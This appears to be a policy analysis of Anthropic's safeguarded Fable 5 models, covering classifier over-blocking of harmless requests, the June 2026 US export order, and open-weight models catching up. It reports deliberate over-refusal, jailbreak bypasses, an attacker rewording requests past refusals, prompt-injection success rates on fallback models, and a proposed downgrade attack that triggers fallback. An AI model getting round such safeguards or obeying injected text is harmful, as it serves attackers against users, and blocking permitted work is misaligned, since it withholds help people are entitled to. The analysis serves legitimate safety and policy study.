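A classifier gives each request a score, and its developer chooses the score at which to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set this threshold low enough to block requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these extra blocks a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

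Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 requests in a million are harmful. A classifier that blocks only what looks clearly dangerous might catch 90 of them, along with 500 harmless requests. A stricter one that allows only what looks clearly safe might catch 99, along with 20,000 harmless requests. The stricter classifier therefore stops nine more harmful requests but blocks 19,500 more harmless ones. Almost everyone it blocks will have done nothing wrong, though this could be worthwhile if one of the nine requests would have shut down a hospital.

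The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only a narrow kind of request, and with a wide margin, a person who gets slightly past the classifier reaches something that was probably harmless. Anthropic said at the end of June that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor in this sense. The margin would not stop a universal jailbreak, which would get past it along with everything else.

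The requests beyond the margin are ones that Anthropic considers ambiguous, such as a search for flaws in a program. Fable 5 blocked these too, although defenders make them every day. A US government order forced Anthropic to suspend the model, and when the company restored it on 1 July, it had added a classifier that flagged harmless requests even more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

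In biology and chemistry the blocks were even broader, and most requests went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had some evidence for this caution. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI expert, used the new model to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs produced better plans than every specialist pair. The pairs had 16 hours for work that the graders thought would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. If the model can replace scarce expertise for people protecting crops, it might do the same for people attacking them. But six pairs is a small sample, and the exercise tested planning, not laboratory work.

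### What the restriction costs users

Anthropic said at launch that fallback occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this is an average, and the rate varies widely between users. Someone drafting contracts might never see a block, while a biologist would see one for most professional questions.

The loss in performance also shows up in tests that have little to do with hacking. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, including simulating physics, checking mathematical proofs and making programs run faster on AI chips.

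| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42.0% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |

Since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the 5.1-point difference should come from the safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that a footnote on Anthropic's launch page attributed the difference to tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The word "earlier" suggests that safeguards may lower the score of the product on sale by less. Chance could also account for part of the difference, since each score has a standard error of up to two points and the difference is only about twice its own standard error.

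Mythos 5.1 led Opus 5 by 8.6 points on this test, and Fable 5.1 led it by 3.5. The safeguards took away about five points, more than half of what a customer would otherwise gain by moving up from Opus 5.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% since June. The company still blocked work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. If Anthropic judged the cut safe after two months, most of the original blocks had probably stopped harmless questions.

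Fable 5.1 went further and let everyone search source code for flaws, as Opus 5 already did. It also blocked much less defensive programming than Fable 5 had. Its safeguards still triggered more often than those of Opus 5, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a model that was better at attacks.

### Limits that users could not see

One of the four restrictions was originally hidden from users. In the first edition of its report on Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had limited the model's effectiveness at developing leading AI models, for example at building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Users would receive a notice for the other three subjects, but Anthropic wrote of the limits on AI development that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user".

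Anthropic disclosed the limit in a report of more than 300 pages, but a user would not know when it was operating. An engineer who got a poor answer could not tell whether the problem was too hard, the question was badly worded, or Anthropic had held the model back. Anyone comparing AI models on such tasks would have unknowingly included the restriction's effect in their results.

Hiding a limit does have a practical advantage, because rivals can't tell which requests they need to rephrase. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. But it also sells AI models, so it had an obvious commercial interest in not helping competitors. Its own report describes the measures in one heading as "competitive use safeguards".

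Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy, criticised the hidden limits, and Anthropic reversed its decision to hide them, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic published a revised report in which requests about developing leading models go to an Opus model, as requests on the other subjects do. Users of its apps now get the same notice. The restriction remained, so the change addressed the secrecy but not whether an AI company should be able to stop its customers from doing research that competes with its own.

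The episode also shows how much users have to take on trust. A foreign buyer of Netscape's browser could look up the length of its keys, but someone using an AI model over the internet cannot inspect what happens between the question and the answer. They would probably not have known about this limit if Anthropic had not published it.

### Attacks that succeeded on the fallback model

Fallback also has a security drawback. An attacker can hide instructions in the emails, web pages and files that an AI agent reads, which is called prompt injection. For example, an email might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's private messages. The attacker is someone other than the user, and the user may never find out about the attack.

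Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's resistance to prompt injection with the blocking classifiers on, so Opus models answered some of the requests. The figures in the table don't include the effect of the separate prompt injection detectors that many Anthropic products use.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share that went to a fallback model | Successful attacks on the fallback | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 itself |
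|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first automated attacker | 95% | 9.77% of requests | 0 of 369 requests |
| Coding, stronger attacker | About 64% | All of the successes | 0 of 2,826 requests |
| Using a web browser | About 16% | 21 | 8 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Attacks collected in public contests | 23% | 1 of 1,653 runs | 4 of 5,471 runs |

In both coding tests, every successful attack was on the fallback model, Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts overall, or roughly nine in ten of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered. In the browser test, about a sixth of the attempts produced nearly three-quarters of the successes. The other two tests don't show this pattern.

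Anthropic cautions that the coding and screen tests deliberately favoured the attacker, who could practise on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker would not know the target so well and would risk discovery with every failure. The fallback was used so heavily partly because, as paddo points out, the tests consist of attacks, which the classifier is supposed to react to. An ordinary programmer would not see 95% of requests go to Opus 4.8.

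The zeros also don't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, for two reasons. Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that the classifier let through, and those may have been the weaker attacks. In at least the first coding test and the browser test, the attackers had also trained on older Claude models, so their methods were probably better suited to Opus 4.8 than to Fable 5.1.

Even so, a customer who gives Fable 5.1 access to private files is also relying on a model that is easier to hijack. The extra detectors cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, and no browser attack succeeded against Anthropic's full set of protections.

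A different fallback model might also help, because a less capable model is not necessarily easier to hijack. Claude Sonnet 5 is less capable than Fable 5.1, yet the stronger attacker succeeded in only 19.47% of attempts against it when Sonnet 5 reasoned before answering. Alternatively, Anthropic could stop the conversation instead of handing it over, but that would leave long tasks unfinished.

The company found a milder version of the same problem in general behaviour. In about 720 simulated investigations of each model, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 without them. The older models it falls back on agreed to some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. But their help is less useful to somebody planning harm, so the combination is not necessarily more dangerous.

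By September, Anthropic was sending blocked biology and AI-development requests to the newer Opus 5 but still sending blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. One likely reason is that Opus 5 is much better at writing attacks. A better fallback model makes a block less annoying, but it also gives more help to anyone who was rightly blocked.

### Who gets Mythos

Anthropic planned from the start to lift restrictions subject by subject, rather than offer only the two levels of access that the names suggest. The first users of Mythos 5 got it with the cybersecurity classifiers off. Approved biologists were to get the same model with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cybersecurity ones still on. Keeping those on is sensible because a cancer researcher doesn't need help breaking into computers, and it limits the damage if somebody steals the researcher's account.

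Biologists could get access to Mythos 5.1 through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which at first accepted only American organisations, according to paddo. Security workers did not yet have an equivalent route, so Anthropic advised them to apply to its Cyber Verification Program and use Opus 5 until that programme included Mythos.

Enterprise customers could also benefit from Mythos 5.1 indirectly, through Claude Security. This product uses the model to search a customer's programs for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. The customer gets the full version's results but cannot give it other work, so Anthropic has to judge one product instead of millions of separate requests.

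The current pair came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same design, with one underlying model and strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. Organisations can now apply for Mythos through either of the two verification programmes that Anthropic had recently expanded. The price has fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the public version as available to individual subscribers as well as companies.

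Vetting solves a problem that classifiers cannot, because a request to test a network's defences may come from its owner or from a thief, and the wording often doesn't reveal which. But vetting favours organisations that can prove who they are. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may find that harder than a bank would, and has fewer other ways to find flaws. Approved users can also misuse the model or lose control of their accounts.

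Neither vetting nor classifiers protect the weights. Anthropic conceded in June that a well-resourced state making a determined effort could have "a significant chance" of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority.

OpenAI planned much the same division for Astra, while Google at first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted experts.

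Google's approach avoids the false alarms and the fallback problem, because Google doesn't have to sort the public's requests. Google also withheld the model from people who wanted it for contracts or physics homework. Anthropic and OpenAI served those people sooner, but they had the harder task of recognising dangerous requests among all the others.

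## The June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals everywhere from using either model without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. The order was the first export control on specific AI models, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Anthropic had designed Fable 5 as a weakened version that anybody could safely use, but the government put it under the same restriction as the full version.

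### Eighteen days

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

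Anthropic then negotiated with officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time".

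Fable 5 stayed off until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, but was still negotiating its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

The full version therefore became available again before the weakened one. This makes sense if the government trusted its choice of users more than it trusted Anthropic's classifiers. Approved network defenders already had Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers, so a way to bypass them gave these users nothing new. But the classifiers were the main reason to think a public release of Fable 5 was safe.

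### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The Commerce Department had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said an is-informed letter does not need their approval.

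Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's guide, identifies the two powers that the letter cited:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation lets BIS, the department's export control bureau, require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get an item.

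The regulation was poorly suited to an order that covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power under the 2018 act.

It was also unclear whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But BIS had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reasoning covers Fable 5's users, because they saw the model's answers but not its weights or code.

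The government could reply that customers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that a skilled programmer can also partly reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government had a plausible case. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped somebody build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify controlling the dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all of them, the government would have to show that Anthropic's classifiers could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

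In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it. When BIS acted in November against Chinese companies renting chips abroad, it avoided the question of whether the law covered remote access by requiring a licence to ship the chips.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

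### What Amazon's researchers found

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only the flaws, which it called minor and already known. It disclosed the code on 30 June.

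Anthropic compared Fable 5's results with those of less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If the comparison is right, the order could not have kept this particular help from Chinese intelligence, which could have got it from a Chinese model.

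But the first thing someone obtains through a gap in the safeguards may not be the most dangerous thing available. Anthropic answered that the gap allowed only requests within Fable 5's safety margin, which are probably harmless. This is convincing for the flaws but less so for the code, because Anthropic's July list of uses includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 is supposed to block.

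The classifier that Anthropic added before restoring Fable 5 blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also produces more false alarms. The 99% figure does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist other techniques.

Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the original and the improved safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This does not prove that Lutnick was wrong, since even the strongest safeguards anyone has built can be too weak for the danger they are meant to contain. But his first letter gave no details of the government's concern, so Anthropic could not tell from it how strong the safeguards had to be.

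As far as the public record shows, one demonstrated bypass was enough for the government to stop treating the restricted model as safe to export. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, notes that a well-known figure had also claimed on X on 10 June to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards, and officials may have taken this into account. The government reacted to the possibility that a later bypass would expose all of Mythos 5's hacking ability, which Anthropic says neither of these did.

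### Arguments over the order

Lutnick's letter said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly defended the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said the government first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

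Anthropic replied that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company suspected that no developer could yet make a model immune to jailbreaks. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

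Anthropic's conclusion follows if any bypass disqualifies a restricted model. A defender of the order could set a narrower standard, under which a bypass matters only if the full version is as dangerous as Mythos 5. Older models could then stay on sale, since bypassing their safeguards gives an attacker less. That rule would be reasonable, but the government did not announce it. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills.

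The government's motives are harder to judge because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. But OpenAI was under pressure too. Axios reported that its model had also gone through government reviews, which OpenAI called unsustainable.

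More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, criticised the whole approach, arguing that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist". This is a strong objection to controlling software that people can copy, but Anthropic's servers are a chokepoint. The company cut off access worldwide within hours, although it could not separate foreigners from Americans.

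In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless set out the case for the government. Loveless wrote that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a leading AI model is exactly the kind of dual-use technology they exist to govern. This argument supports some control over such models, but it does not address the complaint of Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

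The European Union had gained access to Mythos earlier in June, after weeks of talks, and lost it almost immediately. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said the order underlined "Europe's need for technological sovereignty", according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026). Earlier that month, the Commission had announced measures to reduce Europe's dependence on American and Asian technology. The order gave it a new example of the risks of that dependence, because European defenders had lost a tool through no fault of their own.

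### Four criteria for judging a bypass

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how serious a bypass was. Working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic proposed four criteria on 30 June and published a fuller draft in early July:

- **Capability gain** is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Help that speeds up an expert scores higher than help that is useful only to a beginner.
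- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models somebody needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

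Evaluators add up the four scores and convert the total into a level from 0 to 4, where each level is several times as serious as the one below. They can raise the level if the total seems to understate the danger, for instance when several bypasses are more dangerous together, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find Log4Shell before then would have been serious. The same bypass would get level 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

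The Amazon finding would also get level 0 under this rule, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did. That is a reason for some caution about the scale, since Anthropic led the drafting just after losing its main product for 18 days. The comparison with existing tools also has the same drawback as Google's comparison with rivals' public models, because one careless release lowers everyone's scores. Anthropic replies that blocking help that is widely available elsewhere hinders defenders without stopping attackers. This is true of a single request, but the general level of available help can still rise.

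The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic. On 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easily an attacker could deploy it, and resembles CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for ordinary software flaws. A shared scale would let a developer and a government judge severity by the same measure, but someone would still have to decide which level justifies switching a model off.

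Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praised it for letting anyone submit a finding without signing a secrecy agreement and letting researchers warn other affected companies. But Anthropic does not pay for reports, and the channel does not cover jailbreaks that get the model to help with biological or chemical weapons. Most other developers excluded jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

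### What Anthropic promised the government

Lutnick said that in return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list has four commitments:

1. It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to work with the testers.
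2. It will quickly tell the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them.
3. It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research on AI security.
4. It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Some of this continued earlier work, since Anthropic had been giving the government models to test for nearly two years. Outsiders also can't easily check the promises, because most of the testing and reporting is private. Anthropic has since released two newer Fable models to the public.

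The commitments fit the approach in President Trump's executive order of 2 June, issued ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order lets developers voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

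## How far the older cases apply to AI models

The US government's order of June 2026 reminded several computer security writers of the encryption disputes of the 1990s. *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026), a commentary by the security firm LMG Security, recalled how the government had treated encryption software as a weapon and investigated people who shared it. In ISACA's *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability*, a security practitioner argued that the government lost that dispute because "you can’t create export controls on mathematics", especially when researchers publish their work and competitors rebuild the technology themselves.

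Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reached a similar conclusion from current evidence. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to focus on securing computer systems. His main example was a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often with vague instructions. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the man got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren concluded that nobody can distinguish legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent.

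That is a good argument against relying on classifiers alone, but it supports vetting, which examines the user as well as the request. The safeguards in his example were also much looser than those of Fable 5.

The comparison with mathematics is only partly right. One programmer could turn a published cipher into working software, but reproducing a leading AI model also takes thousands of chips and a lot of data. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argued that China lacks both the most advanced chips and enough data. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, others can copy them as easily as they copied PGP.

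A 40-bit key exposed the messages of anyone who relied on it. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the customer loses some help, but the block doesn't normally expose anything. Defenders lose more than other customers because they need some of the same help as attackers.

The most important difference between export-grade encryption and limited AI models is whom the limits have to stop. The encryption limits mainly affected ordinary users and did little against determined ones. Most ordinary users rarely notice the limits on AI models, which have to stop determined attackers. The encryption case suggests that determined attackers are harder to stop than ordinary users.

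### Control after release

Nvidia and Netscape could not take back what they had released. The US military could change the GPS error within minutes, but only for everyone at once. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change a classifier for all users, close one account or give one customer looser settings. Anthropic said in June that it was setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of bypasses, and that it would start deploying countermeasures against the most severe kind as soon as it had confirmed the danger.

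A developer gives up most of this control when it publishes the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai said on 14 August that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It gave selected security partners access while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the safeguards included systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks.

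Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the weights, so anyone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own computers can leave out the screening and monitoring. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

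Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but other testers found similar weaknesses in earlier open-weight models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again.

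The same permanence is useful to honest customers, because nobody else can change or withdraw a model they have already downloaded. European defenders lost access to Mythos overnight in June, but no American order could have switched off an open-weight model on their own computers.

### How far behind the open models are

A restriction on a closed model matters less once attackers can download an equally capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general ability. He took an open-weight model's score on an index of AI capability and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

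The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. It also varies by publisher. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared only models that the public could use, so his figure does not measure how long open-weight models took to match one that a company was withholding.

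In October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared cybersecurity skills alone for Epoch AI. They found that the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3, was about as good as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

| Model | Released | Cybersecurity score |
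|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected users | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 171 |

Some of these scores come from only a few tests. The six to seven months are also counted to mid-October. GLM-5.3's weights had been out for about seven weeks by then, so attackers had waited roughly five months for a model of that level. GLM-5.3 still scored below Mythos Preview.

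*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports a later, more direct comparison on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, the full version of the original Fable 5, though neither completed the hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On this evidence, the classifiers on the original Fable 5 withheld a unique skill at attacking networks for just under five months. The result does not show that Kimi is also as good as Mythos 5 at writing attacks on browsers.

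The gap between open models and the leading ones has changed less than the models themselves. AISI estimated it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026, and in December thought it was broadly unchanged. Public tests may understate the gap. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen, which may explain part of the difference.

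Attackers also need hardware to run the models they download. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of four H100s and leave none for the computation itself. A criminal group can rent that much hardware, but most people don't own it. They may soon be able to run similarly capable models on their own computers, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year.

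These delays are short compared with those for older technologies. China expanded its own satellite system over two decades, and Huawei still could not replace Nvidia's chips in 2026. But a developer can renew the delay by restricting each new model. If Anthropic restricts every new Mythos and the gap stays at five months, people who rely on open-weight models will always be about five months behind approved defenders. The restriction on any one model loses most of its purpose after a few months, so a developer could then safely loosen it, provided it had measured what open-weight models could do.

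### Copying by distillation

A buyer of Nvidia's chips cannot use them to make more chips. But a customer of an AI company can use a model's answers to build a rival. Distillation works as follows:

1. The copier sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks.
2. It saves the answers, including any worked solutions.
3. It trains its own model to produce similar answers to the same questions.

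The new model learns from finished solutions, which is cheaper than discovering them by trial and error. The copier never needs the original weights.

*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working as an agent for about half the cost, and that some researchers suspect Z.ai distilled it from those two models. Opus 4.8 is unlikely to have been the main source, because it came out on 28 May and GLM-5.2 followed in mid-June, which left Z.ai about three weeks to collect answers and train on them. GPT-5.5 had been available since April. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber tasks.

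A copier can learn less from a weakened version than from the full one. Fable 5's classifiers keep most answers about hacking out of the data a copier can collect, and one classifier is meant to detect distillation. The copier can still learn general programming, which is much of what hacking requires, and then train the missing skill separately. Axios reported that Z.ai had improved GLM-5.3's ability to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with the 83.8% Anthropic reported for Mythos 5, although small differences in how developers run the test can change the result.

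### What defenders did with the time

Nearly five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A restriction that short can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, was meant to let them do so. Fasano and colleagues wrote that its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models.

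That total counts the flaws found, whether or not they have been fixed. Someone still has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and get it onto users' machines, and the repair can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws and wrote working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a malicious page was enough to let an attacker read files on the user's computer. Publishing more fixes therefore gives attackers more clues until users receive the updates.

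Defenders might have found some of the flaws without Mythos, the withheld model. According to Axios, researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models, and the security company Aisle said its own AI system beat Mythos in several tests. If so, delaying Mythos gave defenders less time than the dates suggest, because attackers could have found those flaws too.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, first argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence of new harm. A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people in the industry called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but was nervous about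 it. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive change the whole industry would have to make quickly. The number of disclosures is an ambiguous measure, however, because it also rises when defenders find and report more flaws.

Attackers can also do a great deal with less capable models. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a private AI agent can help criminals at many stages of an attack. Uren thought that by June the man in Addis Ababa could have automated his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own computers. Withholding Mythos did not delay attacks of that kind.

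Defenders therefore had reason to do more with the time than look for unknown flaws. AISI noted that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and AI-enhanced defences. Basic measures such as installing updates promptly also protect against weaker models, and they shorten the time attackers have to exploit a flaw after its fix becomes public.

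The Pentagon used a similar delay well with GPS. It degraded the civilian signal until it had learned to jam that signal in a single region, and then it could stop. Software defenders will never finish their work in this way, because programmers keep writing new flaws. But the flaws defenders fix while a model is restricted will stay fixed when open-weight models catch up.

### The fallback model and the downgrade attack

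In a downgrade attack such as FREAK, an attacker made a browser and a server use a weak mode that the server kept for old customers. The fallback from Fable 5 to an older model could be exploited in a similar way. Text that sets off the classifier moves the conversation to the older model, and every successful prompt injection in Anthropic's coding tests was against the fallback. An attacker could therefore put suspicious text in a web page so that an AI agent reading the page would switch to the easier target.

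The two cases differ in several ways. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's best public model until Fable 5 came out, and nobody had weakened it so that outsiders could break it. In FREAK, factoring one 512-bit key gave an attacker a reliable way into a server's connections for days, but hijacking Opus 4.8 took repeated attempts and often failed against Anthropic's extra detectors. Anthropic's apps also show users a notice of the switch, while FREAK's victims had no warning. The notice is less useful when an agent is working unattended.

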